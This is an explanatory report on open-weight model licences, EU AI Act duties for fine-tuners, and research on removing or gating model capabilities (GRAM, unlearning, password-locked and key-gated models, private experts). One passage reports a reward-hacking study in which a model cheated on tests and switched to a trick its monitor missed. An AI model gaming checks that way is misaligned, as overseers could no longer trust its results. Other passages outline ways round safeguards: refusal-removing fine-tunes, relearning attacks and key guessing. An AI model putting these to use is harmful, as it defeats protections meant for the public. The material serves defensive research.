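An application's licence label often omits the restrictions on the model it uses. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces licence labels from datasets and models on Hugging Face to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a model had a use-restricting licence, the application had the same type of label in 4.2% of cases and a permissive one in 77.9%. Of 321 labelled applications built on StarCoder, a code-writing model with a RAIL licence, 314 did not have a RAIL label.

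*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an earlier audit by the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that only 0.4% of applications kept such terms. The two studies used different samples, so the higher figure in 2026 doesn't show that people have become more careful. Models may lose restrictions even before they reach an application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences on Hugging Face tended to shift from commercial towards more open ones as people built new models from old ones.

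These figures count labels, so they probably overstate the number of actual breaches. For example, a programmer can publish an application under the MIT licence that fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face, where StarCoder's own terms still apply. A missing label also doesn't show that anyone has used the application for something forbidden. But the next person to adapt the application may never learn that the restrictions exist, which worsens the problem of notice in court.

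There is much less evidence of enforcement. Meta says it cannot see the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models, so it depends largely on news reports and on tips sent to the address in its use policy. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta said this was unauthorised and violated its policy, but it had no practical way to take the model back. No reported court decision seems to have enforced a use restriction in one of these licences against a fine-tuner, although companies may have sent warnings privately.

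The licences may still influence careful deployers. A hospital's lawyers will read the terms before anything is built on a model, and they have reason to object if the hospital could later have to delete the finished product. Someone who tunes a model for fraud has already accepted much greater legal risks, so a licence is unlikely to deter them.

### The move to permissive licences

Many open-weight models have no use conditions in their licences. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences allow any use and mainly require people who pass the model on to keep the copyright and licence notices. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, while an acceptable use policy was cited for only 21.2%.

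Google and Meta have since moved in the same direction. In April, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the first Gemma model with that licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents this as a way to spare developers from having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, reports that Meta chose the same licence in August for Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (individual weights). The older terms continue to apply to the older models, so the rules for a fine-tuned model depend on the exact version underneath:

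| Base model | Licence | Limits on use | What a fine-tuner must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Llama Community License | Yes, through Meta's use policy | A copy of the licence and a notice |
| Gemma before version 4 | Gemma Terms of Use | Yes | The use restrictions, as an enforceable provision |
| StarCoder | RAIL | Yes | The use restrictions |
| Most Qwen models | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | The licence and notices |
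| Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | The licence and notices |

Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licence nor the model cards (the descriptions that accompany a model) mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache licence grants rights too broadly to allow such limits, so anyone who tunes Qwen can probably treat the policy as advice.

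A company could still restrict how others use a model it had tuned from Gemma 4, because the Apache license allows it to add its own terms. Those terms would apply only to the company's version, so its customers could tune the original instead.

### When the EU treats a fine-tuner as a provider

The EU's AI Act applies whatever the licence allows. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models). The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

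If a model was trained with 3×10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Tuning 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens then takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or about 4×10^20 operations, which is 0.04% of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the deployer would have to train on roughly 2.4 trillion tokens, while a hospital with 100,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each has 100 million.

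A fine-tuner who cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if the model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 otherwise. In the example, the threshold would fall by a factor of 30, to about 3.3×10^22 operations, because the developer had not disclosed its figures. The billion-token run would still use only 1.3% of that threshold.

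The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Even a fine-tuner who exceeds the threshold has to document only the change and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models, including risk assessment. The Commission's *General FAQ* gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce providers' duties with fines. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

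Hosted fine-tuning makes it harder to say who modified the model, because the customer chooses the data but the host runs the training and keeps the weights. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. Compared with someone who fine-tunes a downloaded copy, a customer of a hosted service may therefore have a better argument that it is not responsible for the modified model.

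The guidelines also affect how developers write licences, because providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties. A provider loses this exemption if its licence allows only non-commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. But the licence may include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The provider may also verify people before they download the model, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Google therefore did not have to drop all its use restrictions to get the exemption under EU law.

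### Changing the purpose

Article 25 of the AI Act contains a separate rule with no computing threshold. If a company changes the intended purpose of an AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk, the company takes on the duties of a provider for that system. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, a use the Act normally treats as high-risk, becomes a provider even if it has only written new instructions and has not trained anything.

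The original provider normally has to supply information and technical access, but it can avoid handing over documentation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a sentence in the terms of use can have a legal effect in the EU even if the developer never enforces it, because the employer must then meet the high-risk requirements with less help.

### What the EU rules leave out

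Neither rule covers a small fine-tune that removes a model's refusals without giving it a high-risk purpose. Such a fine-tune can take far less computing than the billion-token run in the example, so the person who does it does not become a model provider. The original model in the example is below 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its developer has no duty to assess systemic risks unless the Commission designates the model. Anyone who builds a product on the tuned model may have duties for that product, and ordinary criminal law still applies to what people do with the model.

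For larger models, the original developer probably keeps more of the responsibility. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by saying that the developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification of that size would change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the loss of refusals after fine-tuning is now among the easiest to predict. On this reading, a developer must assess the risk of a very capable model without its refusals before publishing the weights.

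## Can a model be trained so that single capabilities can be removed?

Fine-tuning can undo refusals because the model still has the underlying capability. If a model had never learned the capability, a fine-tuner would have to teach it from the beginning. A developer could train a separate model for each capability profile, leaving out different text each time, but as Wybitul noted, this is far too expensive. Researchers have therefore tried to produce all the profiles from a single training run.

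### Leaving the text out

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Data filtering removes text on a sensitive subject before this stage begins. Other removal methods are usually compared with data filtering because a model cannot output what it never learned, though it may infer some of it from related material.

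Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which reduced ability in other subjects less for the same loss of medical ability. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. Their largest filtered models were as poor at medicine as if they had been trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

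The hard part of filtering is identifying the hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models. The classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A developer who relied on it would discard more than 8% of the training data. Filtering also produces only one fixed profile per training run, so five profiles need five runs.

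### Taking knowledge out afterwards

Unlearning takes much less compute. The developer trains one model on everything, then trains it a little further to make it bad at the unwanted subject. But the knowledge often stays in the weights.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model. A developer makes the model unlearn 1,000 facts, then an attacker fine-tunes it on 500 of them and asks about the other 500. If the model can answer those too, it must have kept those facts, since the attacker never taught them. In earlier evaluations, attackers recovered more than 88% of the supposedly lost knowledge from models treated with leading unlearning methods. Harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can also restore some of it, so a deployer might accidentally undo the removal.

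Shilov and colleagues compared methods for removing knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, a well-known method, 50 steps of fine-tuning were enough to restore the model's knowledge of biology to the level of an unfiltered model. Models trained on filtered data needed 325 to 350 steps.

Unlearning is getting better. *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) changes how the corrective training updates the weights. One version of the method produced a model that stayed close to one never trained on the data, even after fine-tuning on a tenth of the removed material. That is a fairly mild attack, but the result suggests that unlearning's vulnerability to fine-tuning may not be permanent.

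### How GRAM works

Training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of text, using the gradient to determine which way to change each weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of blocking some of these adjustments depending on the batch's subject, so that knowledge of that subject collects in weights the developer can later remove.

Roland and colleagues developed this into GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in July 2026. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. They start with an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models. Each of its blocks contains an MLP, a group of artificial neurons that seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge. GRAM keeps this MLP as an always-active core and adds one small module beside it for each sensitive capability. The output of the layer is a sum:

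h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch that is either 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. A module whose switch is 0 adds nothing to the sum.

During training, each batch has a label that determines which parts of the model make the prediction and which parts learn from it. On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The software then always updates the virology module, but updates the core only with a certain probability, called the auxiliary spread. If this probability is zero, the core learns nothing from virology papers. If it is one, the core learns from all of them, and the knowledge is no longer confined to the module.

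On a batch of general text, training always updates the core. With a second probability, called core robustness, it also attaches and updates a randomly chosen module. This trains the core to work both with and without modules attached.

To remove a capability after training, the operator sets the module's switch to 0 (ablation) or deletes the module's weights. The switch can also be set between 0 and 1. In one experiment, gradually raising it from 0 to 1 increased the capability smoothly and left general performance unchanged.

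Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest version of the method, in which the general weights are frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the experiments on real scientific papers, however, Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0.5, so the general weights also learned from about half of the sensitive batches.

### The compute ratio

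To measure what a model has lost, Roland and colleagues start from its loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts text. They then convert the loss into a share of training. The baseline is an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data. They record its loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve L(s), the loss after s steps. Running the curve backwards gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach any given loss:

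compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and reached the tested model's loss after 6,000, the tested model scores 0.6. A score of 1 means the tested model matches the finished baseline, and a better model can score above 1.

The score is best used for comparing methods, with filtering as the reference. Even a low score can mean only a small increase in loss, because loss falls fast at first and then very slowly. If loss fell with the 0.1 power of the number of steps, for instance, a model with a score of 0.6 would have a loss only about 5% higher than the baseline's, so that score does not mean that 40% of the knowledge is gone.

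### Children's stories with removable topics

The first test used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 26 million parameters, that had a separate module for each of four topics. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one with none of the four topics and four with only one of them each.

GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept and 0.77 on those it removed, while filtering scored 0.96 and 0.78. When a story opened with a boy hearing a whirring noise outside his house, the model with the alien module continued it with a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, the model wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

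Removing stories about deadlines lowered the score to 0.61, but removing those about bygone eras lowered it only to 0.90. Filtering gave nearly the same scores, so GRAM did not cause the difference. Stories set in the past probably share so much with other stories that a model can learn to predict them without training on any.

In the same test, raising the auxiliary spread probability from 0 to 1 improved scores on the kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised scores on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With the core robustness probability at 0, the core scored 0.98 alone and 0.87 with a module attached, because the modules had never processed general text. At 1, the core's score alone dropped to 0.79 because it had come to depend on the modules. Roland and colleagues recommend moderate values for both probabilities.

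### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four sensitive domains. Three of these domains were papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The fourth was code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

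Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with four alternatives. Filtering again required five separate training runs. For separate fine-tunes, they trained a model only on general text, then fine-tuned a full copy of it for each domain. For LoRA, they kept that general model fixed and trained one adapter per domain. The fourth alternative, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject.

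They then tried to restore the removed capabilities by fine-tuning every model on 512 sequences from the removed domain, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes and keeping the best result. The scores below are compute ratios from Roland and colleagues, averaged over the five profiles.

| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains | Removed domains after fine-tuning | Cost of five profiles |
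|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | Five training runs, five models |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | One run, one model |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | One run, one model |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | One run, five models |

The separate fine-tunes performed about as well as GRAM and LoRA, but the operator has to serve five models. MaxEnt seemed to have removed the most capability before the attack, but afterwards it was almost back at the baseline. A developer who tested the finished model without attacking it would therefore have picked the worst method. The attack recovered slightly more capability from GRAM than from filtering.

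GRAM's lead over filtering on the kept domains is less impressive than it looks. Roland and colleagues think the modules benefited from what the model learned in the other domains, but they also set GRAM to sample the sensitive text at three or four times its share of the data, which would help too.

The results also varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. When GRAM kept only virology, Lisp fell to 0.07 and nuclear physics to 0.65, but cybersecurity fell only to 0.76. The LoRA version was similar, with 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. The cybersecurity label covered only research papers, so the core probably learned much of the subject from the general text, which was full of code and web pages. A drop to 0.76 does little for a developer who wants to withhold the ability to attack software.

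### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the test with models of seven sizes, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size. This time they reported only the profile that kept virology and removed the other three domains.

| Parameters | GRAM, removed | GRAM, after fine-tuning | Filtering, removed | Filtering, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
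| 50 million | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

GRAM removes about as much as filtering at every model size. Both remove more as the model grows, probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn things that only the specialised papers contain.

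Part of the growing resistance to fine-tuning comes from how the test works. The attacker always has half a million tokens, which is over a fifth of the text on the domain that the smallest model would have seen in pretraining, but about 0.2% for the largest model. A more determined attacker would recover more, even from a filtered model.

The scores are also relative to a baseline that improves with model size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A regulator worried about what a model can do would care more about its absolute performance than its relative score.

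At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored a surprisingly high 1.51 on virology, the domain it kept, compared with 1.01 for filtering. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in their training code. At the smaller sizes, each update used a single kind of data, which hindered the modules, so the researchers compensated by showing the sensitive text more often. For the largest model, they switched to updates that mix kinds of data but did not reduce the extra sensitive text. A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation, since the same switch raised GRAM's score on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed its score on removed ones. But nobody has rerun the largest model with the extra sensitive text reduced, and the two largest sizes had only one run each.

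### Turning on several modules at once

Up to this point, LoRA adapters do about as well as GRAM. One of the two differences appears when a deployer needs more than one restricted capability. For example, a defence laboratory might work on both viruses and nuclear materials.

Four modules, each on or off, give 16 possible profiles. GRAM was never trained with more than one module active, so it was not obvious that several would work together. With all four on, virology scored 0.95, compared with 0.99 when only the virology module was on. With all four LoRA adapters on, virology dropped from 0.95 to 0.78 and general text from 0.95 to 0.76. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

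GRAM's general performance also fell, from 0.96 to 0.90. The published results cover only six of the sixteen profiles: the core alone, the core with each single module, and the core with all four. The other ten, with two or three modules, will probably work but should be tested.

### When half the labels are missing

All these experiments relied on every batch having a correct label, which no developer can count on. Roland and colleagues therefore trained 400-million-parameter models after removing the labels from half of the data. For filtering and LoRA, they had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. They trained GRAM on those batches with all its modules switched on and updated every part of the model.

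GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed domains, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. GRAM's advantage shrank after fine-tuning, when its score rose to 0.76 and the others stayed at about 0.85 or 0.86. Still, this is the only test in which GRAM removed clearly more than filtering, the supposed gold standard.

The proposed explanation is called absorption. The labelled virology papers turn one module into the part of the model that is best at virology. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, most of the adjustment goes to that module without anyone directing it there. Shilov and colleagues, whose method is a direct predecessor of GRAM, found signs of this in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They wanted to remove the Spanish but left 20% of it (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they switched off the Spanish part, the model was only as good at Spanish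 as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it.

In both tests, labels were missing at random, but real classifiers make systematic mistakes. If a classifier never recognises virology in patent applications, for example, there would be no labelled patents to train the module to absorb the unlabelled ones. Roland and colleagues list this among the questions they want to study.

### Adapters for those who only fine-tune

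LoRA's good performance matters because few organisations pretrain models, while many can train an adapter. Roland and colleagues also found that the form of the added modules makes little difference. They tried GRAM with LoRA-style modules and the fine-tuning method with MLP-style modules, and the training procedure determined the result in both cases.

But their adapters were attached to a model that had never been trained on the sensitive text. Detaching the virology adapter removed virology because the underlying model had hardly any knowledge of it. If a hospital instead trains an adapter for an ordinary model on its discharge letters, detaching it removes only what the model learned from the letters. The model keeps all the medical knowledge it had before.

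In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) froze a finished Qwen model and trained a separate set of added weights to use software tools. These weights raised the model's success rate on an outside test from 51% to 72%, and a LoRA adapter of the same size raised it to 71%. An operator can switch off either addition, but Huang and Singh explicitly do not say that the original model lacks the capability. A developer who wants removable capabilities therefore has to plan for them before pretraining, while a deployer can only make its own additions removable.

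Adapters may also do worse with more material. The sensitive text made up only 1% of the data, and the models were trained on it in a single, short fine-tuning phase, conditions that suit LoRA. Earlier research suggests that adapters may be too small to learn a subject at the scale of pretraining.

### Six million removable articles

No outside team seems to have repeated the GRAM experiments yet. The best independent evidence for the general approach comes from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), which describes a similar method developed at the same time. That method is for removing individual documents, for instance after a copyright claim, rather than broad capabilities.

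Each layer of the model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 "sinks", because a separate module for every document would be far too large. Every document uses the shared neurons and 100 of the sinks, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the document's title. Two documents may share a few sinks but almost never all 100. Facts that appear in many documents end up in the shared neurons, while a fact that appears in only one ends up in that document's sinks, where other documents interfere with it less.

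Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles so that each article could be removed separately. When they switched off an article's sinks, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article but kept those that also appeared in other articles, much like a model retrained without it. In a second experiment, they removed the Harry Potter books. Fine-tuning on part of the books then restored the rest no faster than it taught them to a model never trained on them. The same fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps. On four standard tests of general ability, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

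This supports GRAM's central claim that a model can learn from all its data together and still keep some knowledge where it can be removed. An important difference is that Ghosal and colleagues let the shared neurons learn from every document, while GRAM restricts what the core learns from sensitive text. Ghosal and colleagues also have to decide in advance what counts as a document or source, and their method cannot cleanly remove anything that spans several of those units. It builds on *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which isolated memorised text less well when half of the repeated passages carried inconsistent labels.

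### Overlap, later training and production

The most basic limit on both filtering and GRAM is that some dangerous capabilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them. For example, a programmer who understands how software manages memory already knows part of what is needed to find memory bugs. The score of 0.76 for cybersecurity may be an early sign of this problem.

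Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, so it is also unclear what the scores mean for real tasks. Loss usually tracks performance on other tasks fairly well, but nobody has checked whether a model without its virology module fails at the particular laboratory steps that would worry a biosecurity expert.

Someone could give the model the missing knowledge, for example by pasting a virology textbook into the conversation. In a discussion under the LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, one reply was that removal would still help, because the developer of a hosted model could notice the textbook and the attacker would need more computing power. The first reason does not apply to a downloaded model, because its developer cannot see the conversation.

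Companies also train their models a good deal after pretraining, to follow instructions and to solve problems by trial and error. Nobody has yet put a GRAM model through these stages, which might strengthen or weaken the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouragement. It uses gradient routing in later training to deal with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, for example by rewriting the test meant to check its code.

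The researchers' monitor could recognise only one of three ways to cheat. When they penalised the model, Qwen3-8B, for the cheating the monitor caught, it switched to another trick and used it on about 26% of the tasks. When they instead routed the flagged attempts into a removable set of neurons and then deleted those neurons, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero. The model still solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before training. Gradient routing can therefore work at this stage, though the experiment removed a bad habit rather than a body of knowledge and did not begin with a GRAM model.

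Five billion parameters is small by current standards, and Roland and colleagues expect adding GRAM to a company's training system to take considerable work. Anthropic has not used it in any production model and is "not sure it ever will". GRAM may be more attractive for open-weight models, because a developer could publish them without the sensitive modules. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the research as one of the promising ways to make such releases safer.

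## Can one running model give each customer different capabilities?

A host usually serves many customers from one set of weights, so giving each customer different capabilities means choosing a capability profile for every request. The GRAM modules of Roland and colleagues have switches that would allow this, but a developer has to plan for them before pretraining. Other researchers have tried to add such control to models that were already trained. The earliest attempts put the permission in the prompt.

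### A password in the prompt

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a secret password. Each model learned to copy a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was not. They hid these abilities deliberately to study whether testers could uncover an ability that a model has but does not show, and did not intend the method as access control.

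Greenblatt and colleagues easily unlocked the models without the password by fine-tuning them on good answers. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often restored most of the missing ability, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also restored ability on others, in some cases even those locked with a different password.

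In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled access with a key, a string of ten random tokens that an authorised user puts in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They trained models to prefer a full answer to a medical question when the key was present and a refusal when it was absent. In their test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered every question it was supposed to answer, and 99.67% of its answers were to those questions.

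Guessing the whole key is infeasible because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^10, or about 10^45, possible ten-token keys. Liu and colleagues tried ten random keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. But they didn't test partly correct keys, such as one with nine of the ten tokens right. If a partly correct key had even a slight effect, an attacker could work out the tokens one at a time.

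The more serious weakness is that anyone who knows the key can pass it on. Liu and colleagues list their use of one fixed key and two levels of access as limitations. If a hospital gave all its doctors the same key, it could not cut off one of them without changing the key for everybody, which would mean retraining the model.

*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) identified further problems with password-locking. It made models worse at tasks that were not locked, cleverly written prompts could get around some locks, and nobody had shown that one model could support several locks. The paper proposed using the host's account records instead, since a host already knows which customer sent each request.

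*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a different system, also called Locket, that still uses a key in the prompt, in this case to protect personal data in a fine-tuned model. A special token in the first position selects an adapter that can reveal the data, and any request without that token goes to an adapter that masks it. The token is not in the public vocabulary, and the host can replace it without retraining the adapters, which SudoLM does not allow. Anyone who steals the token gets the same answers as its owner until the host replaces it.

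### Choosing adapters by account

In *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the host trains a separate LoRA adapter for each group of documents with the same access rights. The host excludes the adapters a user may not use, and software then picks the most relevant of the rest. In the paper's hospital example, a cardiologist and a finance employee both ask what the average cardiac visit costs, but only the cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records.

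*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets several organisations train modules on their own private data without sharing it with each other. If a user does not have permission to use one organisation's data, the operator can leave out that organisation's module, and with it everything the model learned from that data.

The adapters built by He and colleagues instead add refusals. The service attaches one for every feature the customer has not paid for, such as advanced maths. In their tests, the model refused all requests for locked features and lost less than 7% of its performance on the others, and fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded. But the model still has the locked skills, so this method is better suited to selling maths help than to withholding virology knowledge.

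### Running a model with fewer components

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, January 2026) applies the principle of least privilege to the computation inside a model. A monitor collects information about the request, such as the prompt and data about the user. An allocator uses this information to set a privilege level, g, and an enforcer runs the model at that level. The allocator and enforcer correspond to the decision and enforcement points of ordinary access control, except that enforcement happens inside the model's computation.

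The enforcer acts on weight matrices, the tables of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. It replaces a matrix with a sum of simple components, each the product of one column and one row, and uses only the first g of them:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here b₁ is the first column of a matrix B, a₁ is the first row of a matrix A, and so on. If there are 1,000 components and g is 300, the layer uses only the first 300. A higher g includes all the components of a lower one, so raising g only adds to what the layer can compute. The host can lower g for one request and restore it for the next without changing the stored weights.

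Removing components from an ordinary model ruins the text it produces, so Rauba and colleagues first fine-tune it to work at every setting. At each training step they run the model twice, once with all its components and once with a randomly chosen smaller number, and train it on both results.

Rauba and colleagues tested this on small models. Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, had to judge whether the brackets in a string were balanced. Lowering g hurt its accuracy much more on hard examples than on easy ones. They used this to compare rules for the allocator. One rule starts with a low g and raises it while the model remains uncertain. This rule reached the same accuracy with fewer components on average, but needed several runs for hard questions.

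That rule would be a bad access policy on its own, because a difficult question about a pathogen would make the model uncertain and the allocator would then give it more privilege. A host would also have to limit the privilege available to each account.

A single setting for the whole model also weakens its performance in every subject. Rauba and colleagues therefore reduced the components only in selected layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model. Most of these changes had little effect, but a few lowered performance in some subjects much more than in others. By combining changes, they could lower the model's scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little loss elsewhere. They caution that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may recover the suppressed capabilities.

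### Private experts

A host that adds the restricted part of a model itself does not have to search for the right components. Huang and Singh, for example, gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model extra weights for using software tools. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that some of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The added weights form 16 private experts in each of two layers.

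Trusted account data determines which pool of experts a request can use. Before the router chooses, the system sets the score of every expert in the other pool to minus infinity, so the router cannot select any of them. At those two layers, an authorised request uses only private experts, and any other request uses only the original ones. The prompt can influence which experts the router picks within the pool, but it cannot change the pool.

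The system grants access only if a field in the account data has the logical value true. If the field is missing or misspelt, or contains the word "true" as ordinary text, the system denies access.

Huang and Singh tested the system in 64 scenarios. In some, the user claimed to be an administrator. In others, permitted and forbidden requests ran side by side in one batch, or a forbidden request tried to reuse the cache (stored intermediate results that save the model from repeating work) of a permitted one. The system should have denied access in 96 events across the scenarios, and no private expert ran in any of them. Readings from separate sensors on the experts matched the router's log.

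For comparison, they put a similar gate on a LoRA adapter with almost the same number of weights. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times when the gate should have kept it off, compared with about 2.9 million times when access was allowed. That is only 0.04%, and another implementation might have no stray calls. But someone who checked only the gate's setting would have believed the adapter was off.

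The private experts were not always useful. They raised the share of tasks completed by 5.0 percentage points, or just five tasks in 100, on a benchmark similar to their training data, and by 21.3 points on an outside benchmark. On a third, which Huang and Singh kept sealed until they had fixed every detail of the experiment, the score went from 15.0% to 14.4%. The access control worked on all three benchmarks, including the third, where the private experts added no measurable value.

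A denial means only that the added part did not run. The public model can often use tools without that part, and Huang and Singh write that denial "must never be marketed as proof" that a user cannot elicit the capability.

The guarantee also depends on the host's identity service, routing code and cache manager, since a fault in any of them could let an unauthorised request through. It does not cover an authorised user who passes answers on to somebody else.

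### Profiles that combine

Copying answers is harder to reason about when every customer has a different profile. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, September 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such profiles combine. Vanagas also worked on the least-privilege networks, and the new system uses the same mechanism with many more settings. In Qwen3-1.7B, the host can separately set each of 84 matrices to one of ten levels, which gives 10^84 possible profiles.

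One profile is lower than another if none of its settings is higher and at least one is lower. Many pairs can't be ordered this way, because each profile is higher than the other in at least one setting. But any two profiles have a *meet*, which takes the lower of the two levels at each setting, and a *join*, which takes the higher. Mathematicians call an ordered set with these properties a lattice.

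The meet applies to one customer with several restrictions. If one profile restricts biology and another restricts chemistry, a customer who should have neither gets the meet of the two. The join matters when customers pool their answers. Suppose there are only two settings, with levels from 1 to 5, and the model can answer chemistry questions only if both are at 4 or above. The host denies chemistry to customers A and B, but at different places:

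| Profile | First setting | Second setting | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 1 | 5 | No |
| Customer B | 5 | 1 | No |
| Meet of A and B | 1 | 1 | No |
| Join of A and B | 5 | 5 | Yes |

Each customer's profile passes the host's test on its own, but the join of the two profiles is (5,5), which is full access. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require the host to test the join as well if it thinks A and B might work together.

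In practice, A and B exchange only text and never run the model at (5,5). Vanagas and colleagues prove that a group can do at least as well as its best member in each subject, because the members can send every question to whoever gets the best answers. Sending questions this way would achieve nothing in the example, since both customers fail at chemistry. They might do better by splitting a problem into steps, some that A's version can solve and some that B's can, but the proof does not show how much this would help. The join is the lowest profile that includes everything either customer has, so it is a sensible place to test, but the proof does not show that it is an upper limit on what they can do together.

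A host can avoid the problem in the example by denying chemistry at the same place for everyone. If A has (1,5) and B has (1,3), their join is (1,5), which still blocks chemistry. But the host can then no longer choose the least damaging restriction for each customer. If one member of the group is allowed to use chemistry, no arrangement of settings helps, because that person can forward the answers.

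The experiments suggest that separate searches can easily arrive at different settings. Vanagas and colleagues searched for three profiles, one each against biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity profile had no settings in common with the other two, so three of the four joins gave exactly full access. Each profile restricted a different subject, so this was not in itself a breach, but two profiles against the same subject could also have no settings in common.

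### How much the profiles removed

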